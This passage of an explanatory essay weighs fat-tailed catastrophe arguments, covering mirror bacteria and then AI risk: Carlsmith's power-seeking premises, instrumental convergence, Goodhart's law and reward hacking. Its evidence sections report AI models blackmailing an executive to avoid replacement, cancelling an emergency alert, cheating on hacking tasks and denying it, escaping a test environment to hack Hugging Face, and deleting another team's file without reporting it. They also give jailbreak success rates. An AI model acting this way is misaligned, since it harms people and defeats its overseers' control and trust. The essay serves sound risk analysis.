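At R = 1, the total size follows a power law with an index of ½. Most outbreaks still die out quickly, but because the index is below 1, the average size is infinite unless something limits the spread. When R is below 1, sizes follow nearly the same power law up to a cutoff, beyond which larger sizes become exponentially rarer. The cutoff is around 200 copies when R is 0.9 and around 20,000 when R is 0.99. The tail is therefore eventually thin, but someone who had seen only small outbreaks could hardly tell an R of 0.99 from an R of 1.

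If R is above 1, each start either dies out by chance or keeps growing until something outside the process stops it, such as a shortage of food or hosts. With an R of 2, about one start in five dies out. Forty doublings turn one copy into about a trillion, so the harm depends almost entirely on where growth stops.

Repeated starts also make a takeoff more likely. At an R of 1.1, about 82% of starts die out, but with ten independent starts there is an 86% chance that at least one takes off. Cooper and Sweere similarly say that many arrivals of mirror bacteria in new habitats might fail, but each one adds to the risk.

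The model also shows that the propagation test is too crude if it considers only whether something can reproduce. A modified gene that passes from a crop to a wild plant can copy itself, and perhaps an AI system can too, but under this model neither has a fat tail unless its R is near or above 1.

### Whether R would be above 1

Nobody has measured R for a mirror bacterium. It would depend on how fast the cells divide compared with how fast they die. A bacterium that divides leaves two cells and one that dies leaves none, so R is twice the chance that a cell divides before it dies. In a steady population, a cell is as likely to divide as to die, so R is 1.

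Suppose that viruses and predators cause half of all deaths in such a population, and that a mirror version escapes them but grows more slowly because it can't use some of the available food. If it divides 30% more slowly, R is about 1.17 and it can spread. If it divides 60% more slowly, R is about 0.89 and one escaped cell leads to an average of nine cells before its line dies out. These numbers are invented, but they show why scientists who agree about the mismatch can disagree about the danger.

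Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to grow slowly but not starve. Most sugars in nature have the wrong handedness for them, but many other nutrients have none. They also note that viruses are the most common cause of bacterial death. Cooper was one of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for a non-profit set up to promote discussion of mirror life, so their assessment is not independent.

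Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports on modelling which suggests that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. If so, R would be below 1 wherever natural competitors are present. That would be a strong reason to doubt the ecological disaster, but it would not show what happens inside an animal's tissues, where there are normally few competing bacteria.

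The evidence about infection is also indirect. Some defences work regardless of handedness. For example, certain immune cells can swallow latex beads and asbestos, and could presumably swallow mirror bacteria. Cooper and Sweere explain that if the defences work in parallel, those that still function could partly compensate for the others, but if each depends on the one before, a single failure could disable the whole response.

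As a rough guide, they point to inherited disorders that disable one major part of the immune system. At least 40% of patients with the disorders they describe die despite aggressive treatment, and a mirror bacterium would probably evade more of the immune system than any one of these disorders disables. But the comparison may exaggerate the danger. These patients die of infections by ordinary microbes, many of which have specialised ways of invading tissue, and Cooper and Sweere expect these mechanisms to fail in mirror form. Those who made the comparison reply that a mirror bacterium could cause harm without them, just by entering through a wound and multiplying.

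Some existing antibiotics should still work against mirror bacteria. But antibiotics usually rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection, and no drug could remove the bacteria from soil and oceans.

### A danger that nature has not tested

Mirror bacteria pass the mechanism test because the warning describes a path to catastrophe in steps that a sceptic can dispute. They can also spread, although whether they would depends on R. The tail-evidence test is harder to apply because there is no record of accidents. The branching process gives a theoretical reason to expect extreme outcomes only if R is high enough. That is still better evidence than Taleb and colleagues had for crops, because biologists can investigate the growth and death rates that determine R.

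There is also no outside evidence that bounds the risk, comparable to the cosmic ray evidence that reassured physicists about colliders. Weitzman's argument from natural selection, which reassured him about modified crops, doesn't apply to mirror organisms because no series of mutations could have produced one. The Earth's long record of surviving small natural variations is irrelevant for the same reason.

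Ting Zhu, a biochemist who studies mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, wonders whether mirror organisms might have always existed in nature (Zhu, 2025). Nobody has found any, but if scientists discovered some that had lived alongside ordinary life for millions of years without overrunning it, that would put a limit on the estimated danger, much as the Moon's survival does for strangelets.

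Experts convened by the British government in January 2025 noted that many of the risks would remain unknown unless somebody created mirror life. Cooper and Sweere are more hopeful. An ordinary bacterium surrounded by mirror nutrients faces nearly the same problem as a mirror bacterium surrounded by ordinary ones, so researchers can study growth without making the dangerous organism. Such experiments could provide a partial outside bound. Researchers would learn less from them about deaths, which also depend on how predators and immune systems respond to a whole cell.

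### Zhu's objection

Zhu's main argument is a version of the proves-too-much objection. He writes that if a possibility as distant as mirror life justifies a moratorium on basic research, precautionary rules would be needed for all sorts of dangers in biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science. He says it would have been premature to ban alternating current long before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning long before it produced insulin.

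Neither example closely matches mirror bacteria. Alternating current can kill people but, unlike bacteria, can't reproduce. Biologists paused some cloning experiments in 1974 because of fears about what the new organisms might do. The experiments resumed under safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, and insulin made by the new method reached patients in 1982. The fears proved largely unfounded, which supports Zhu's view that early alarm can be mistaken, but the episode also shows that a narrow pause need not prevent a technology's benefits.

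Zhu's argument is stronger when he questions the biology. A bacterium contains complex carbohydrates called glycans, whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA. The immune system might therefore respond more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to the isolated mirror molecules that researchers have tested.

He also thinks a mirror organism is well beyond present-day science, whereas two of the scientists behind the warning suggested in Think Global Health that it could be possible within 10 to 30 years. Zhu proposes that governments wait to decide on restrictions until someone has assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, because by then scientists would know more about which rules were needed. This plan depends on a mirror version taking much longer, as he expects. If he is wrong, there may be little time to agree on rules. Restrictions also become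 harder once people depend on a technology, as the history of PFAS showed.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Zhu says that prohibiting organisms that could endanger health or the environment should be uncontroversial, and Adamala and colleagues want most research on mirror molecules to continue without new restrictions. They disagree mainly about work that falls between the two, because Adamala and colleagues also call for controls on some of the most advanced precursors of a mirror bacterium. The article in Think Global Health concedes that nobody has yet worked out exactly what those controls should be or how to enforce them.

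### What the alarm has cost

According to the same article, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped, as far as its authors know. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy say they will not fund attempts to create it. Craig Venter, a pioneer of synthetic genomes and one of the scientists behind the warning, said in JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* that a halt was warranted until scientists better understood the risks.

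Official bodies have mostly supported this position. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) reports that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the warning's recommendations in September 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium the same year. In February 2026, a Chinese arms-control association and an American non-profit jointly called for international safeguards. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board said such safeguards should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

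None of this is a binding international ban. Ireland (2026) says in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing the creation of mirror life is proving harder than one might think, despite wide agreement that it would be a bad idea. Existing systems for detecting disease outbreaks would miss mirror life because they recognise only molecules of the usual handedness. MacKenzie and colleagues propose detecting mirror cells with polarised light, and say researchers could develop the method safely by testing it on ordinary organisms.

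So far the precautions against mirror bacteria have required little sacrifice. No patients relied on the bacteria and no company sold them. Their main expected use was to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. Some scientists gave up a long-term ambition, and others have spent time at meetings. In Sunstein's terms, the worst case of refusing mirror bacteria is mild, whereas refusing Golden Rice may leave children blind.

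When a precaution requires giving up so little, the decision does not depend on a precise probability. MacKenzie and colleagues call the threat unlikely but severe, without giving a figure. If creating a mirror bacterium had a 1 in 10,000 chance of eventually killing 1% of humanity, the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths, for an organism with few benefits that people can't get in other ways. That probability is invented, but it is far too high for the argument to be a Pascal's mugging.

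Restrictions would do more harm if they spread to mirror molecules in general. These molecules break down slowly in the body and provoke only a mild immune response, and Zhu reports that dozens are in development as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. He acknowledges that some could turn out to be toxic or become pollutants, but they can't copy themselves, so their R is zero. Regulators can assess them as they do other new chemicals.

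## Artificial intelligence: whether the causal mechanisms are specified

Biologists can explain step by step how a mirror bacterium might kill someone, but arguments about AI differ in how much of the path to catastrophe they describe. Some describe the whole path, as in the scenario where a terrorist uses an AI system to design a pathogen and then releases it. Others identify a cause but leave the route open, much as a spectator can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing the moves. A few identify neither a cause nor a route and rely on how little anybody understands AI.

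| Argument | Cause of the harm | Route to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People will use AI to build weapons | Malicious people gain new abilities | Described step by step |
| AI systems will seek power over people | Their goals conflict with ours | Described in outline |
| A far more capable AI would defeat humanity | The same conflict, with a larger gap in ability | Left open |
| Nobody can rule out disaster | None given | None given |

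An appeal to ignorance alone would have applied equally to the printing press, so critics are right to reject it. The Ethics Centre's argument about the burden of proof and Altman's remark about unknown waters both come close to such an appeal. The other arguments make claims about AI systems' goals or abilities, and people can examine at least some of them without waiting for a catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

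The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument about power-seeking in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gives each premise of the argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

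| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
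| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here means a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential, which need not involve extinction. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. When he used low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

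Carlsmith warns that a long chain of premises can make his probability estimate too low. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, they may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true when they judge the later ones, and an AI could take power in a way the premises don't cover. He also suspects that his estimate could be too high, because specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

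The chain at least lets a critic dispute one premise and see the effect. Someone who puts premise 5 at 10% and accepts Carlsmith's other numbers gets a total of 1.3%. New evidence can also change the total. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. If the first two premises are now certain and Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, the total is 10%.

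Carlsmith contrasts this danger with a nuclear accident because a power-seeking AI would actively work against the people trying to stop it, whereas contamination is hard to contain but isn't trying to spread. He is less specific about how the AI would win. He mentions hacking, buying or stealing computing power, paying or threatening people, political influence and biological weapons, but only as illustrations, and he expects that a real case would involve methods nobody can anticipate. He also describes obstacles. An AI might need laboratories, factories and time, other AI systems might oppose it, and people would probably tighten controls after each serious failure. Not knowing how an AI would win therefore matters most for premise 5.

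### Whether most goals lead to power

Premises 3 and 4 rely heavily on instrumental convergence. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this idea, some means are useful for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them whatever their final goals are. His examples include staying in operation and acquiring resources. An AI with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of selling shoes would both benefit from more computers, and neither can succeed if somebody switches it off.

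Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a fixed set of states, each of which has a reward. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in that state, and V(s) is the total the agent can collect from there onward by making the best choices. Each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Power is therefore roughly the reward per step that an agent could expect from then on, before anyone knows its goals.

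Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power. More exactly, if one state offers all the possible futures of another (after relabelling) and some extra ones, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first state as favour the second. Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down, a single state it can never leave, or enter a room with nine states and stay in whichever it likes best. If the ten rewards are random, shutting down has the highest reward, and so is the best choice, one time in ten.

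In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful but denies that this makes catastrophe likely. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires that AI systems would seek power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. The theorems don't establish this, since an agent could avoid shutdown to keep helping people.

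Thorstad also imagines that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave and where it can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and the room still has nine, the highest reward is in Dreamland 91% of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or an intelligent agent would see that the 90 states are all much alike, in which case counting states does little to predict what it will do. Alexander similarly argued against Cowen that people can split a list of possible outcomes as finely as they like.

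His remaining objection is that training an AI is nothing like shuffling its rewards. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but that doesn't mean the person nearly became one.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes even less about the agent. He imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but that the odds of it choosing to promote its own survival or acquire resources are no better than even. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, for example, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

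Other philosophers disagree about how much of the idea is correct. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Christian Tarsney defends the idea's "kernel of truth" in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but he accepts that in many situations no option clearly gives the agent more power than the others, so the idea can't be used to predict what the agent will do.

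These criticisms are strongest against the version of instrumental convergence that is supposed to hold whatever an AI wants. That version is a prediction of catastrophe based on ignorance about the AI's goals, much as the unknown-tail argument is one based on ignorance about outcomes. But companies train AI systems to complete tasks, often using imperfect measures of success, and this training could make power-seeking either more or less likely than it would be if their goals were random. Gallow concludes that understanding the danger requires more careful empirical work.

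Thorstad's own evidence about trained systems is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it answered no, giving sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify the right answer, but AI systems don't always follow rules they can state.

### Predicting defeat but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a bolder argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect current training methods to produce AI systems with preferences very different from ours, and they think a superintelligent one would kill everybody as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They don't claim to know how it would kill us. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, compares this to playing against the chess program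 Stockfish, where a weaker player can easily predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

The comparison with Stockfish is a good answer to anyone who refuses to worry until they hear exactly how an AI would kill us. It also doesn't apply to the printing press, which has no goals and doesn't respond to what its opponents do. But people are confident that Stockfish will win because it has an enormous record of wins, its designers built it to win, and both players start with the same pieces. Nobody knows that any of these things will be true of a conflict between humanity and an AI.

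Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that chess players can see the whole board, whereas generals and scientists constantly meet surprises. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence might need less than a week to learn to design new forms of life from DNA. The review replies that living things are too complex for anyone to predict without experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. A human can also hold their own against the chess engine Stockfish by running another copy and playing the moves it recommends. A rogue AI might similarly have to defeat people advised by other AI systems.

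titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested how much the starting position matters. The blogger, an amateur player, took on Stockfish after removing its queen and lost only one of ten games. Humanity would also start with a large material advantage, since it controls the factories, armies and power stations. It could lose some of that advantage before any conflict began. Carlsmith notes that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by then, which would make it easier for an AI to control.

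The sharpest attack on the book comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they object that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain any AI behaviour after the fact, by attributing bad behaviour to alien drives and good behaviour to training that taught the system to seem friendly. By the same reasoning, Barnett and colleagues say, one could suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. They add that the bad behaviour in the book's examples, such as blackmail and antisemitism, is human rather than alien.

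The last point is not very reassuring, because a system with human vices and abilities far beyond ours could also be dangerous. The charge of unfalsifiability is only partly fair, since someone who predicts that superintelligence will be safe can't be proved wrong before it exists either. But Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster, and a theory that makes so few predictions about existing AI systems can't justify that much confidence.

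A more useful part of the dispute is about whether people will be able to learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods developed on weak systems will have to work on the first try with a system that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. Such a period would give people time to find and correct problems, unless AI speeds up its own development too much. Even with plenty of time, corrections help only if they still work on more capable systems.

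### The opposite complaint

Some writers have tried to describe the missing steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional company uses AI to speed up its own research and produces a system that secretly works towards goals of its own. In one of the two endings, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, builds a safer system and stays in control.

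Critics of such scenarios argue that their detail makes them improbable. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a 12% chance. Detail can also make a story more persuasive than it should be. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group's estimates were over three times as high, although an invasion and a break together cannot be more likely than a break alone.

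Any exact story of an AI disaster is improbable, but this doesn't show that disaster is improbable overall. Stockfish, a chess engine, is almost certain to beat a beginner, even though any particular winning game is extremely improbable in advance. It would also be unreasonable to dismiss an argument without a scenario as unfalsifiable and one with a scenario as too specific.

A better approach is to separate the steps the argument needs from the details that only illustrate it. The dates in *AI 2027* could all be wrong, and the AI could use some other weapon, without affecting the basic argument. But if developers could reliably prevent AI systems from acquiring unintended goals, the disaster in the story wouldn't happen. Most of Carlsmith's premises are necessary steps, and researchers can test some of them separately, just as biologists can study mirror molecules without making a mirror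 bacterium.

### Evidence for single steps

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, using 16 models from several developers. In the best-known test, a model managed email for a fictional company and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. In a more contrived test, several models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict with the model's assigned goal, harmful behaviour almost disappeared.

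The experiment shows that models can seek leverage over people without instructions to do so. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals. In another version, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it said the situation was a test. Models that can recognise tests may therefore look safer in testing than they are.

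More recent evidence relies less on contrived dilemmas. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models tested by the UK AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks without being prompted to, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It treats its results as minimum figures because the AI system that checked the full record of each model's reasoning and actions may have missed some cases.

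In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to the journalist Deepa Seetharaman. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have seen similar escapes in their own tests. It adds that the British institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project.

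The Hugging Face break-in is probably the best evidence that AI agents will acquire access they shouldn't have because that access helps with a task. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, in a trained system rather than one with random goals. But the agents were trying to get test answers, and the damage was far below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

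| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Two of the most capable models are also among those that cheat least, so more capable models don't inevitably behave worse. Even a low rate can matter at scale, since a rate of 0.8% means eight cases in every thousand tasks. Cheating may also lead to worse problems. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

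Axios reports that OpenAI also slowed the release of a model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety testing after finding that its hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level. This is some evidence against the second half of Carlsmith's third premise, since a company may find a dangerous model less attractive to release. But OpenAI was responding to Astra's abilities, and a model that hid unintended goals might not cause the same concern. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, which fits Barnett and colleagues' expectation that developers will correct problems as they appear.

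Other steps in the argument have no direct evidence. None of these incidents shows an AI system keeping a long-term goal of its own and hiding it through months of ordinary work, behavior that Carlsmith thinks could make power-seeking hard to detect after release. There is also no evidence that AI systems could overcome determined opposition from governments and companies, as premise 5 requires. Researchers can test some of the abilities this would take, such as hacking, but the outcome of a real conflict would depend on how people and other AI systems responded. Premise 6 is mostly a judgment about what makes the future valuable, which no experiment could settle.

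### Misuse by people

Carlsmith's argument leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. Misuse doesn't require an AI to have goals of its own, so the objections to instrumental convergence don't apply. A perfectly obedient AI would make misuse easier. It is also clearer how misuse would cause harm, because people already know how a pathogen kills or how a cyberattack shuts down a hospital.

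Researchers can check whether AI gives people dangerous abilities and whether safeguards stop people from using them. Axios reports that researchers at Stanford have used AI to create a synthetic virus, and OpenAI's "critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra concerns the ability to attack well-protected computer systems. Gray Swan tests safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into helping with something its developer has forbidden. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries against the first model and 12 against the second. In practice, the company might notice and block the attacker, who would still need materials and laboratory skills.

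Some precautions work against both misuse and misaligned AI. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stronger protection against harmful hacking from either cause, including monitoring of everything the model does inside the company. Other precautions work against only one. OpenAI limits Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, which keeps criminals from using them but wouldn't stop the model itself from misusing them. An alignment test before internal use addresses misalignment but not misuse by people.

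The objection that fat-tail arguments would apply to every new technology is stronger against arguments about AI misuse than against those about power-seeking, because older technologies have also helped malicious people. Printed books, for example, have taught readers to make explosives and poisons. To show that AI deserves more alarm than printing, someone would have to estimate how many more people AI enables to cause a catastrophe. For biological weapons, the size of the worst case would still depend mainly on the pathogen and how well it spreads. AI could help design a more dangerous pathogen, or it could increase the number of people who can release one.

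## Artificial intelligence: whether optimisation makes harms fat-tailed

People can know how a catastrophe could happen without knowing how much rarer it is than a small accident of the same kind. Astronomers can estimate this for asteroids by counting small impacts. Nobody has such a record for AI, so people who expect its harms to be fat-tailed rely largely on theory. One argument is that developers build AI by searching through huge numbers of possible systems or answers and keeping whichever score highest, and this kind of search tends to turn up extreme cases.

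### Goodhart's law

Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they optimise a measurable proxy for it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities tried to exterminate rats by paying for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

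David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy matches the goal imperfectly | A coach who picks basketball players by height alone misses better ones |
| Extremal | The match breaks down at extreme values | Sweetness is a fair sign of nourishing fruit, but not of nourishing factory food |
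| Causal | Changing the proxy doesn't change the goal | Moving a barometer's needle doesn't improve the weather |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the proxy | Hanoi's rat catchers |

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from optimising a proxy depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the goal.

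### Choosing the best of a million

Suppose someone has a million options and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the option's true value plus an independent error. The true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If the errors follow the same curve as the true values, the winning score is about 6.9, and on average half of it is true value. The winner is therefore about 3.4 standard deviations better than average, while the best available option is about 4.9 above it. If the errors instead follow a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose power-law tail has an index of 2, the winning score is typically around 850. Almost all of that score is error, and the winner is barely better than an option picked at random.

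| Number of options | True value of the best option | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, fat-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

A wider search finds better options when errors are normally distributed, but worse ones when errors are fat-tailed, because each extra option is another chance for an extreme error to determine the choice.

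### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so the reward is a proxy for what people want. To stop the chatbot from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, developers penalise it for drifting away from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new chatbot's probability of giving an answer to the original chatbot's, averaged over the new chatbot's answers.

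Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely. If the original chatbot's rewards have a fat tail, another chatbot can get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If true value has a thin tail, a chatbot that close to the original is hardly any more useful. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

If some very rare answers have enormous rewards, a chatbot can greatly raise its average reward with little KL divergence from its original distribution of answers. Suppose rewards follow a power law of index 2, starting at 1, so that one answer in a million has a reward above 1,000. If the chatbot instead gives such answers one time in a hundred, its average reward rises by about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.08. Giving answers with rewards above a million one time in 100,000 produces the same increase, with a divergence of only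 0.00015. If rewards followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 200.

Reassuringly, the paper also proves that relaxing the penalty makes the chatbot's true value grow without limit if true value has no upper limit and the errors and true values are independent and thin-tailed. Unlike the proof of catastrophic Goodhart, this proof requires independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the reward model makes thin-tailed errors only about answers of middling quality, so the highest rewards go to middling answers.

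They also measured the tails of a small and a medium-sized open-source reward model. Most of the rewards looked roughly normal, including those for 16,000 answers written by a chatbot, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A targeted search for text with extreme rewards also found little. A chatbot that gave the highest-reward text from this search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open-source reward models as approximately thin-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments use artificial fat tails.

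The available measurements are therefore evidence against fat-tailed errors in reward models of this kind, but they may not apply to other rewards. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent's natural reward is profit, and financial returns are known to have fat tails.

### Over-optimisation with thin tails

Goodhart's law has affected chatbots despite thin tails. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising hard against a reward model eventually made answers worse by a more accurate measure. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward errors depend on true value, so that the most overrated answers are also bad ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, which a chatbot in training can exploit by apologising.

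*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that two normal curves are enough. A system generates n answers to a problem and keeps the one with the highest reward. Right answers have a higher average reward, but the rewards for wrong answers vary more. Choosing among more answers helps at first, until the luckiest wrong answer begins to beat the best right one. If D is the gap between the averages and S is the gap between the standard deviations, this happens at roughly

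n = exp(D²/(2S²))

With D at 1 and S at 0.5, the turning point is about 7 answers. Doubling D moves it to about 3,000, so a developer who tested only a few hundred answers would see nothing wrong.

A thinner tail can also be worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that a proxy's error is independent of the true value, and construct a case in which large errors tend to occur when true value is low. Optimising the proxy then drives true value down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a thinner tail. They say researchers still need to find out how common fat-tailed proxies are in real applications.

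### From a wrong score to a harm

A proxy's errors can be fat-tailed without the resulting harm being fat-tailed. The option that scored highest among the million was ordinary rather than dangerous. Similarly, if a chatbot finds a meaningless phrase that earns a reward of a million, its users still receive only a meaningless phrase.

The harm from an AI's mistake depends on what the AI can do. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about an AI whose goal leaves out some of the things people care about. If the AI uses limited resources as efficiently as possible for that goal, the omission can be catastrophic. The result describes where extreme optimisation could lead, but not how common large disasters would be relative to small ones.

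The damage can also have a fatter or thinner tail than the errors. If each extra unit of error is half as likely as the one before and doubles the damage, the errors have a thin tail but the damage follows a power law of index 1, which has a very fat tail. But a purchasing agent with a budget of $1,000 can't overspend by more than that, no matter how fat-tailed its errors are. A developer who measured only the reward model's errors would miss both cases.

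### Designs tuned to expected shocks

Optimisation can produce fat tails even when the proxy has no error. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, argue that systems designed to perform well under expected shocks become extremely sensitive to unexpected ones, and that the sizes of their failures follow power laws.

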